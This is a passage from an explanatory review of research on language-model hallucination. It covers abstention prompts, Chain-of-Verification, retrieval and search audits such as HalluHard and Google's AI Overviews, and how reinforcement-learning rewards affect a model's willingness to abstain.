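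Moon tested whether the models failed to follow the threshold because they lacked an estimate of how likely they were to be right. Each model was shown its own answer, told the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small versions averaged 0.04. A missing estimate therefore can't be the whole explanation, although some of the models relied about as much on their own estimate as on the supplied one. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but as the table shows, even they barely changed how often they answered real questions.

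The most capable models respond more to these instructions, though still not well. Moon reports that in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiments, four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below a system that never answers. Moon also cites Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. These models have some of the behavioural calibration Kalai and colleagues were looking for, but their decisions about when to abstain don't match the stated threshold.

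Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that telling models the penalty for a wrong answer had almost no effect on whether they answered. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and abstaining scored zero. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Models including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 kept answering nearly every question, even on HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of very hard expert questions. Also telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference.

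On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's normalised score averaged −0.54, while a system that never answers would score zero. When Wang and colleagues instead applied the correct threshold to the model's stated confidence, the score rose to −0.09. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that GPT-5-mini hadn't used in deciding whether to answer. The score was still negative because the stated confidence was often too high.

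How the incentive is described may explain some of the disagreement between these experiments. Kalai and colleagues' rule gives credit for abstaining, whereas Wang and colleagues' rule only penalizes errors. Moon cites a third test, I-CALM (Zong and colleagues, 2026), in which models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also used different models and questions.

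### Wording and brevity

Moon tried several wordings on the 12 small versions with the threshold held at 75%:

| Instruction | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' rule | 20% |
| The rule restated as point penalties | 24% |
| Paraphrase A | 35% |
| Paraphrase B | 10% |
| The rule with a request for a short reply | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

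Results for two paraphrases of the same rule differed by 25 points, far more than results for a 50% and a 90% threshold did. If a study tests only one wording, the reduction in hallucination it reports is for that wording on that model, not for prompting in general.

A prompt can also fail when moved from one model to another. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers reused a threshold prompt written for GPT-4o on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers then had another model paraphrase the prompt 20 times. With 13 of the paraphrases, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, where it should always abstain.

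Developers often ask models for short replies to save money or screen space. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, compared neutral system prompts with ones that asked for brief answers. Many of the questions came from satirical articles and presented their jokes as fact. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, won an election. A model failed if it accepted the false premise, for instance by describing a secret agreement with Italy.

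The brief versions made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a demand for brevity leaves too little room for the explanation needed to reject a false premise. A model can answer "Italy" in one word, but it needs a sentence or two to explain that the story is satire. Moon's results fit this account, since asking for a short reply halved the abstention rate in a different set of models. Moon had also trained a version of OLMo 3 to abstain, and the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to more than 90%.

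Brevity may not do harm in every task. A short biography contains fewer claims than a long one, so it has fewer chances for error. Phare's finding concerns questions that contain something false, and all 17 models tested were non-reasoning models from 2025 or earlier.

The user's wording also matters. When Le Jeune and colleagues had users assert a false claim confidently ("I firmly believe that...") instead of asking about it tentatively, 10 of the 17 models became significantly worse at debunking it, by up to 15%. The change was significant for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Llama 4 Maverick. A system prompt tested only with neutral questions may therefore do worse when users are confident but mistaken.

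### Instructions about supplied text

When the input contains a document or a set of measurements, a developer can tell the model to add nothing to it. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system built this way. The system's prompt supplies every number a patient summary should mention and tells the model to introduce no others. A separate filter then rejects any summary containing a number it can't trace to the prompt. The filter catches invented values but not real values that the model misinterprets. The design doesn't show how much the instruction helps by itself.

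Telling a model to rely on the supplied text is a mistake if that text is false. In a 2025 study published in *Communications Medicine*, a team led by Mahmud Omar at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested how chatbots respond to false information in a prompt. According to Mount Sinai's account, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, the researchers used fictional patient cases that each contained one fabricated term, such as a made-up disease, symptom or test. They gave the cases to leading chatbots twice, first with no guidance and then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate.

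Without the caution, the chatbots routinely elaborated on the fabricated detail, confidently explaining conditions or treatments that don't exist. Repeating the fake term would have been faithful to the prompt, but the explanations were hallucinations because nothing in the prompt or the real world supported them. Medical Economics (2025) reports hallucination rates of up to 83% without safeguards. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said the caution cut the errors "nearly in half".

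That is a large gain for one line of text, but if a rate of 83% fell by half, about two in five cases would still contain an invented explanation. Every case included a fabricated term, so the error rate doesn't show whether the caution also made the chatbots doubt real diseases and tests. A fair test would add cases with only real details and count how often the chatbots questioned them.

A later study led by Mount Sinai suggests that such reminders help many models. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that short safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices in 19 of 20 models, with the overall rate falling from 16.6% to 10.1%. The study measured how models responded to prepared clinical instructions, so these figures are rates of unsafe decisions, not hallucination.

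For summaries of accurate text, some of the published evidence is much weaker than it looks. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, had six models summarise eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology with seven different prompts, which produced 336 summaries. They scored each summary by its similarity to the abstract, using six automatic measures. Some of these count shared words and phrases, and others compare numerical representations of meaning. The average scores were:

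| Prompt | Mean similarity to the abstract |
|---|---|
| "Summarise:" followed by the abstract | 0.545 |
| A request for a concise abstract | 0.505 |
| A concise abstract with five named sections | 0.576 |
| Baseline, with one key sentence repeated | 0.594 |
| Baseline, with two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| Baseline, with one random sentence repeated | 0.646 |
| Baseline, with two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

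Jaaouine and King present prompt engineering as a practical tool for reducing hallucination in summaries, but their scores measure similarity to the abstract, which is a poor measure of accuracy. In the TechCorp example, changing "missed expectations" to "exceeded expectations" reverses the meaning but leaves almost every word in place. An accurate paraphrase loses points for using different words. A model could get a nearly perfect score by copying the abstract, and almost all of these abstracts would fit within the 300-token limit on summaries.

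The scores also point to copying or length as an explanation. Repeating random sentences worked better than repeating sentences chosen for their importance, which would be unexpected if the prompts were helping the models understand the content. The request for a concise abstract scored lowest, perhaps only because a shorter summary shares fewer words with its source. No one checked the summaries for false claims, so the pilot shows that repetition changes how closely a summary resembles its source, but not whether it changes the hallucination rate.

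### Step-by-step reasoning and Chain-of-Verification

The best-known method of drafting and self-checking is Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, it might list Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
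2. It writes questions that would check the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions from its own parametric knowledge. Clinton was born in Chicago, and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It writes a new answer that takes the checks into account and drops both names.

In the simplest version, called "joint", the model writes the questions and their answers in response to a single prompt. The draft is still in the model's context, so the model tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. The "factored" version puts each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft. A further version adds another prompt to compare each answer with the draft. Only the joint version is close to a pure prompting intervention, since the others also add computation.

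The results for biographies separate the two effects. The first two columns come from Dhuliawala and colleagues, and the counts of correct and wrong facts are calculated from them:

| Method | Facts per biography | Share correct | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with examples | 16.6 | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 12.8 | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 11.7 | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
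| Factored, with comparison step | 12.3 | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The full method halved the number of wrong facts while losing about half a correct fact per biography. The joint version removed 2.3 wrong facts but also lost 1.5 correct ones, a much worse trade-off. About two thirds of the improvement in the share of correct facts therefore came from splitting the work into separate requests.

The loss was greater on questions that asked for lists of people. The average answer went from 0.59 correct and 2.95 wrong names to 0.38 correct and 0.68 wrong in the best version. The method removed more than three quarters of the wrong names, but also over a third of the correct ones.

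Step-by-step reasoning did worse. When Dhuliawala and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for Llama 2 70B Chat, the average list gained 0.2 correct names and five wrong ones. The share of correct facts in its biographies hardly changed. Step-by-step reasoning can help with arithmetic, where the answer follows from the question, but a model can't deduce a person's birthplace that way. These models are now more than three years old, and many current ones reason before answering without being told to, so the effects are probably different in size for current models.

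Even in newer models, self-checking can miss a false fact the model has learned, because the draft and the check can contain the same error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that self-checking without outside data may confirm a wrong answer, especially in specialised fields. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that open questions worked better for checking than yes-or-no questions, because the model tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained.

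### Can a prompt add knowledge?

Prompting can't add facts that are missing from a model's weights, such as an obscure birthday. But a model may also fail to produce a fact it has learned, so a prompt might help it answer correctly, not just abstain more often.

Chain-of-Verification gives some evidence that prompting can help a model produce more correct answers. On questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when, the factored version raised precision (the share of given answers that were right) from 40% to 50% and recall (the share of expected answers that Llama gave) from 38% to 46%. Abstention alone could have raised precision but not recall. The extra correct answers must have come from knowledge that Llama already had, because the method gave it no documents.

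The same experiments suggest how this happens. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's original lists were correct, yet it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. The two tasks aren't fully comparable, because listing politicians born in Boston requires the model to recall names from a birthplace, while "Where was this politician born?" supplies the name and requires only one fact. Still, the gap shows that some errors in long answers concern facts the model can recall when asked differently.

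An evaluator can separate this effect from abstention by telling the model to answer every question, once with the new prompt's other instructions and once without them. If accuracy is the same both times, the prompt has improved only the choice of when to answer. If accuracy is higher with those instructions and the input contains no documents, recall or reasoning has improved. A model can have few correct answers to the questions it would otherwise decline, as in Kalai and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5-mini, where most of the extra answers were wrong.

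Evaluators need a separate test to tell whether an instruction makes a model attend more closely to supplied text. They could change one fact in a document, as in the example of the Olympics on Mars, and check whether the model's answer changes with it. If the model follows the altered document more often when given the instruction, the instruction has improved its attention, even though it supplied no new facts. Word overlap can't measure this, so the yeast summaries don't settle whether attention improved.

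The limit on recall is clearest with obscure facts. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared Llama using Chain-of-Verification, a self-checking method, with Perplexity AI, which searches for documents before answering. On biographies, Llama had a higher share of correct facts overall and did better on frequently mentioned facts, but Perplexity AI did better on very rare ones.

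## How much does retrieval help?

Retrieval helps most when the answer to a question is a single fact stated explicitly on a web page. Chatbots tested in February 2026 correctly answered 51–61% of multiple-choice questions about same-day news without web search, and 89–97% with it. The gain is smaller when a model has to write a long answer about what its sources contain. On HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark of such answers, search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, but that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking only from 53.8% to 38.2%.

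### From question to citation

A retrieval system takes a question through six steps, and each can introduce its own error:

1. Query. The model turns the user's question into search terms. If the question contains a false premise, the search terms may contain it too.
2. Search. A search engine looks up the terms in an index and returns candidate documents. The index may lack the document with the answer, or the publisher may block AI companies from reading it.
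3. Selection. The system chooses which candidates to put in the model's input. It may choose a page on the right topic that gives different details.
4. Reading. The model looks for the relevant statement. It may attach a figure to the wrong person or take a proposed law for an enacted one.
5. Answer. The model writes its reply. It may override the document with something it remembers, add details that no document contains, or answer although the documents don't settle the question.
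6. Citation. The model attaches a source to a claim. The source may not support the claim, even if the claim is true.

A bad query, search or selection gives the model poor material but isn't itself a hallucination. The model can then abstain, guess, or faithfully repeat a page that doesn't answer the question.

The documents can come from a fixed collection or from the open web. With a fixed collection, such as a hospital's guidelines or a publisher's database of court decisions, the developer knows what the system can find, but the system can't find an answer that the collection doesn't contain. Software typically splits the documents into passages, ranks them by how closely they match the question and gives the top few to the model. On the open web, a model working as an agent can read the first results, rewrite its query and search again. It can find a page published an hour ago, but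 it can also find satire, outdated pages and pages with errors.

### Questions about the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots, with their built-in web search switched on, to find out which steps fail in practice. Over 14 days, they produced 2,100 questions in six languages from new articles by six regional BBC services. Each was a multiple-choice question with five options about a detail such as a number, a place or a quotation. Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% correctly. GPT-5 answered 85.0% correctly, and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, 69.0%.

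Suzgun and colleagues also ran the questions from the US and Canada service with search switched off, which lowered the chatbots' accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4 averaged 12.2 wrong answers out of 25 a day without search and 0.8 with it, a 93% reduction. Even without search, the chatbots scored well above the 20% expected from blind guessing, partly because many of the stories concerned people and events already covered in their training data.

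The multiple-choice format inflated the chatbots' accuracy. When they answered the same questions both ways on one later day, their accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without them. The multiple-choice format also gave them no way to abstain, so a chatbot had to guess when its search found nothing.

Suzgun and colleagues sorted the 1,497 errors into eight categories, which correspond to the steps roughly as follows:

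| What went wrong | Step | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | Query or search | 38.8% |
| The chatbot used a page on the same topic with different details | Selection | 32.7% |
| It misread the page, or tied a fact to the wrong person, time or condition | Reading | 11.1% |
| It overrode the page with its own reasoning or beliefs | Answer | 8.2% |
| It had the right information but gave a malformed response | Answer | 9.2% |

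Retrieving the right page was therefore a much bigger problem than understanding it. The labels are somewhat uncertain, since three language models assigned them and all three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. For 9.4% of the errors, the models gave three different labels and a fixed rule decided between them. Even if that rule had wrongly put all of those errors in the top two rows, those rows would still account for 62% of the total.

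One of the selection errors concerned the share of the world's merchant sailors who come from India. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language maritime reports gave 10–12%, and the chatbots answered from the English reports. Like "Mars" in the Olympics example, these answers aren't hallucinations, because they agree with the pages the chatbots read. A user who wanted the figure in the article would still be misinformed.

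Hindi was the weakest language for every chatbot, with an average accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 89–91% for the other five languages. The most cited website for Hindi questions was English Wikipedia. Search also helped less in Hindi, raising GPT-5's accuracy by only 15 points, about half its gain in English. The test itself may explain some of this, because the researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the search results. The BBC's Hindi articles also covered more local stories, and the chatbots were less accurate on those in every language.

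Search did little to protect the chatbots from questions with a mistake in them. Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of a set of English questions and added "insufficient information" as a sixth option. One question asked who the six survivors were of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe that killed nine people. The article described only the dead. One option repeated that description, "six friends (including a pair of sisters) and three mountain guides", which could not have been right because it adds up to nine people, not six.

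On questions like this, four chatbots that had scored 88–96% in the ordinary test scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed the mistake in 78% of the questions but answered only 46% correctly. The chatbots had search in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show whether search made them more or less likely to accept a false premise. It does show that retrieving a page containing the truth is not enough if the model searches that page for something else. Each chatbot answered only 100 altered questions, all written to mislead, so the scores are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would run into the problem.

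### HalluHard

A news question needs one fact, but HalluHard requires an answer with many claims and a source for each. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two answers, another model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns.

For each of the three subjects that call for citations, the evaluators used 100 opening questions and took up to five claims from every answer, for at most 1,500 claims per subject. A grading system with web search then checked whether the cited source exists exactly as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim with only partial support counts as hallucinated, but an abstention or a claim whose source the grader could not open for technical reasons does not.

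In programming, the grader judged whole responses, 600 for each model, and flagged any that contained a made-up installation step, import (a line that loads existing code) or function call. HalluHard's average therefore combines a share of claims in three subjects with a share of responses in programming.

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
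|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The average fell by a relative 50% for Opus and 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may use search better.

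The averages hide large differences between subjects. Search lowered Opus's rate by more than 54 percentage points in research and in medicine, but by only 12 in law. The rate rose by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and by 3.3 for Opus in programming. Chance could easily produce rises that small in samples of this size, so these two results are better read as no measurable benefit than as harm. It is harder to explain why search helped the other model with programming but not Opus.

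For research questions, HalluHard's results separate references that don't check out from content that the source doesn't support:

| Research questions | Wrong reference | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

A claim can fail on both counts, so the two columns overlap. Subtracting the wrong references from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source but misreport it. For GPT-5.2-thinking, these made up 47% of claims without search and 46% with it, so nearly all of its improvement on research questions came from citing fewer nonexistent papers. For Opus, this share fell from 45% without search to 23% with it.

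Without search, a reader would catch many of GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucinations by looking for the cited paper and not finding it. When the model has search, the cited paper nearly always exists, so a reader who checks answers by clicking on the link would also have to read the paper to see that it doesn't support the claim.

HalluHard suggests why content is harder to get right than references. Many websites repeat a paper's title, but the details are often only in the full text, usually a PDF, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved. Claude Opus cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which cited research papers more often. Part of Opus's lead may therefore come from citing pages that are easier to read, rather than from reading more carefully.

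Errors also carry over from one turn to the next. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates tended to rise as the conversation went on. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer turned up again later. An early answer stays in the model's input, where it acts like a retrieved document that nobody has checked. In programming, the hallucination rate fell instead, because the follow-up questions tended to narrow to a single function or bug.

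Reasoning effort had mixed effects. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Turning reasoning on lowered GPT-5.2's rate in law far more than search did, but raising the effort further didn't lower it consistently. Opus's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, while the number of different references it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. The grader took at most five claims from each answer, so the rate doesn't reflect how many claims an answer contains, and a reader of Opus's longer answers probably met more false claims in total.

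### Google's AI Overviews

HalluHard is difficult by design. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above many search results, are a more ordinary case. They are now the first result that the search engine's 2.5 billion monthly users see, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). Google describes them as backed up by top web results and says they generally don't hallucinate in the ways other language model products might.

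Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. It judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported:

- 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages. One overview, for example, said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a site that none of its sources mentioned.
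- 2.7% contradicted a cited page. One said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft only loops around it.
- 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed with each other.

Every claim was supported in 41.9% of the overviews, and the other 58.1% contained at least one unsupported claim. If errors were independent, a rate of 11% per claim would put at least one in about 78% of overviews of average length. The actual share is lower, which means that errors are concentrated in some overviews while many have none. In 205 overviews, fewer than half the claims were supported.

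The true rate is probably below 11%, partly because Xu and colleagues did not read the videos and social media posts that many overviews cite. If those sources had supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Claims about weather forecasts and school closures also inflated the rate, because the cited pages had often changed before the researchers saved them. Two people checked 100 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too lenient.

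This is far better than either model's result on HalluHard, but the figures aren't comparable. Trending searches are easier than questions about research papers, and more than a third of the overviews were about sport. Overviews also appeared for only 13.7% of the searches (64.7% of those phrased as questions), and Google says it shows them when it has high confidence in the response. In effect, the system abstains on most searches, which lowers the share of its claims that are wrong. The audit also didn't test the system without retrieval, so it can't show how much retrieval reduced hallucination.

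Citing better sources would not by itself prevent unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the websites an overview cited was largely independent of the share of its claims that were supported, so an overview could misreport a good newspaper as easily as a poor one.

An overview can also mislead by leaving out important information, which checking its claims against their sources can't detect. *Does the Citation Matter?* cites an audit of overviews about baby care and pregnancy in which the vast majority left out basic medical safeguards.

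### Legal research tools

Language models still hallucinate when they retrieve from a curated collection instead of the open web. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal AI tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve from the companies' own databases of cases and statutes. Vendors had advertised such tools as avoiding or even eliminating hallucinations. A response counted as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. By that measure, the tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval.

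One of the tools, Lexis+ AI, described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The cases that set out the test are real, relevant and in the collection, but they are no longer good law. A system that ranks passages by how well they match the question can't detect that from the text of the old decisions.

The hallucination rate also depends on whether incomplete answers are included in the total. Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, had one of the lowest rates, at 17% of all questions, but it failed to give a complete answer to more than 60% of them. More than 40% of its complete answers were hallucinated.

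Magesh and colleagues tested these tools in 2024, and the products have changed since. In the more recent HalluHard, models with search still hallucinated about a third of their legal claims, though its questions are harder and it counts claims, while Magesh and colleagues counted responses.

### When the documents are incomplete

Retrieval can also make a model hallucinate more. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sufficient text, which contains enough information for a definite answer, from text that is only relevant. For example, a page listing Adam Kalai's employer and publications is relevant to a question about his birthday but doesn't give the date.

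The large models of the time (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5) answered well when they had sufficient text. When the text was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The effect was largest in Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Gemma had evidently been abstaining on many questions it couldn't answer, but stopped doing so when given a page of related facts.

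Joren and colleagues suggest that extra text makes models more confident. A possible reason comes from Anthropic's experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which recognising a name switched off the model's default tendency to decline to answer. A page of facts about a person might have the same effect, though this is a guess.

A model can sometimes answer correctly from insufficient text by combining part of an answer from a document with something it remembers, so telling it to abstain whenever the text is insufficient would lose some correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead decided when to abstain by using both a separate judgement of whether the text was sufficient and the model's own confidence. This raised the share of attempted answers that were correct by 2–10%.

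These models are now old, but GPT-5's score on the altered news questions suggests that the weakness persists in newer models. GPT-5 chose a wrong answer about four times in five, even though "Insufficient information" was one of the options.

### Can search check every sentence?

There is a good argument that search can never bring the hallucination rate of long answers close to zero. Even the average AI Overview, which is short, contained about 13 claims and cited about eight pages. A report of several pages may contain hundreds of claims, and nobody can look up some of them, such as comparisons and explanations, because the model put them together itself and they appear on no page.

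A developer could still have the model search separately for each claim that can be looked up. HalluHard's grader works much like this, but only for five claims per answer. Checking every claim would multiply the time and cost, and each check could fail at any of the same steps as the original search. If a check finds nothing, the claim may be false or merely obscure. Deleting every such claim would remove correct statements as well as wrong ones, as happened with Chain-of-Verification.

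For some facts, though, there is no alternative to retrieval. No prompt can make a model recall this morning's news, and training can't include it in time. In the news test, search raised accuracy on the English questions by at least 31 points, far more than any prompt could without making the model abstain. Obscure facts that appeared once or never in the training text also require retrieval.

There is strong evidence that search supplies facts a model lacks. It does much less to make the model report faithfully what it has found, as GPT-5.2-thinking's research answers show. A developer who adds search should therefore compare the model's claims with the retrieved pages, not just check that the links work.

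How much retrieval helps also depends on when the model searches. Many chatbots choose when to search, which works only if they can detect gaps in their own knowledge. In a side experiment with short questions, HalluHard tested models on artworks and papers that don't exist, and on real ones that are little known. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented items and tended to struggle with the real ones, perhaps because their training data contained just enough about them to prompt an answer. A chatbot that searches only when a name is completely unfamiliar would answer questions about these little-known works without searching.

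## When does training reduce hallucination, and when does it increase it?

Training can raise or lower a model's hallucination rate. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on factual questions and tested it on four question sets without retrieval. The model answered 53% of the questions wrongly before training, 75% after training on the correct answers, and 21% when trained instead with a reward that penalized wrong answers but not abstentions.

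Developers who train against hallucination may be pursuing any of three aims:

- Adding facts puts missing knowledge into the weights, so that the model can answer more questions correctly.
- Teaching abstention changes which questions the model answers.
- Rewarding factual long answers changes which claims the model includes in a biography or a report.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make a supplied answer to a prompt more probable. Preference optimisation uses two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Its best-known version is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

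### Adding facts

Training a model on facts it is missing can make it hallucinate more. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that the model hallucinated more as the share of fine-tuning examples with facts new to it increased.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two explanations from later research. The first is imitation, in which a model that can't answer a question copies the style of the answers it was trained on for facts it didn't know. If a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of obscure birthdays, the model learns some of the dates, but it also learns to answer questions about obscure birthdays with a date. The second is spillover, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, so a name learned for one question can turn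 up in the answer to another.

Wei and colleagues found a similar effect in two models they fine-tuned. The table gives averages over the four question sets, without retrieval. The abstention figures were calculated by subtraction.

| | Wrong | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on correct answers | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0% |
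| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on correct answers | 78.7% | 21.3% | 0% |

Both models stopped abstaining entirely, which accounts for nearly all of Qwen's extra errors and about two thirds of Llama's. The rest of Llama's came from a net loss of 7 correct answers per hundred. Wei and colleagues attribute the extra errors to training on answers the models didn't know. That may not be the only cause, because the same kind of fine-tuning cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 83.0% to 16.3%. Training on bare answers evidently damaged more than the recall of facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a follow-up to Gekhman and colleagues' work, gives an equation for such losses, which it calls a "forgetting law".

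Later researchers recommended fine-tuning on facts the model had already learned in pretraining. This avoids the harm, but it gives up on teaching the model new facts.

### What the reward pays for

Reinforcement learning lets a developer choose the reward for each outcome. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. By the threshold rule, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a correct answer instead earns +1 and anything else earns −1, abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer, so even a wild guess has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

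Kalai and colleagues blamed this incentive for hallucination. Wei and colleagues tested its effect by training the same models with each reward.

The training algorithm they used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

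Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. The table works this out for three groups of four answers:

| Four answers to one question | Reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of an abstention | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | +1, 0, −1 | none given | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | Correct or not | none given | 0 | 0 |
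| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | +1, 0, −1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | Correct or not | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | +1, 0, −1 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | Correct or not | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

When the model doesn't know the answer and none of its four responses is correct, the reward of +1, 0 or −1 pushes it towards abstaining, but the correct-or-not reward gives all four the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. When at least one response is correct, the correct-or-not reward discourages abstention exactly as much as falsehood. Scoring failures as 0 instead of −1 wouldn't help, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.

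With the other reward, an abstention has a positive advantage when the group has more wrong answers than correct ones, and a negative advantage when it has fewer. The 50% threshold therefore comes from how often the model answers each question correctly, so nobody has to give the model a confidence threshold.

### TruthRL's results

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both released in 2024, on questions from a benchmark called CRAG. They then tested the models on CRAG and on three sets that had played no part in training: NaturalQuestions, which asks for single facts, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require the model to combine several. They ran every test with and without retrieved documents. The figures are averages over the four sets, as shares of all questions:

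| Model and reward | Wrong, no retrieval | Correct, no retrieval | Wrong, retrieval | Correct, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 53.1% | 32.1% | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| Llama, correct or not | 63.3% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, +1, 0, −1 | 20.5% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen, before training | 61.4% | 22.7% | 46.5% | 38.6% |
| Qwen, correct or not | 70.6% | 28.6% | 50.1% | 47.9% |
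| Qwen, +1, 0, −1 | 12.9% | 18.6% | 14.6% | 37.6% |

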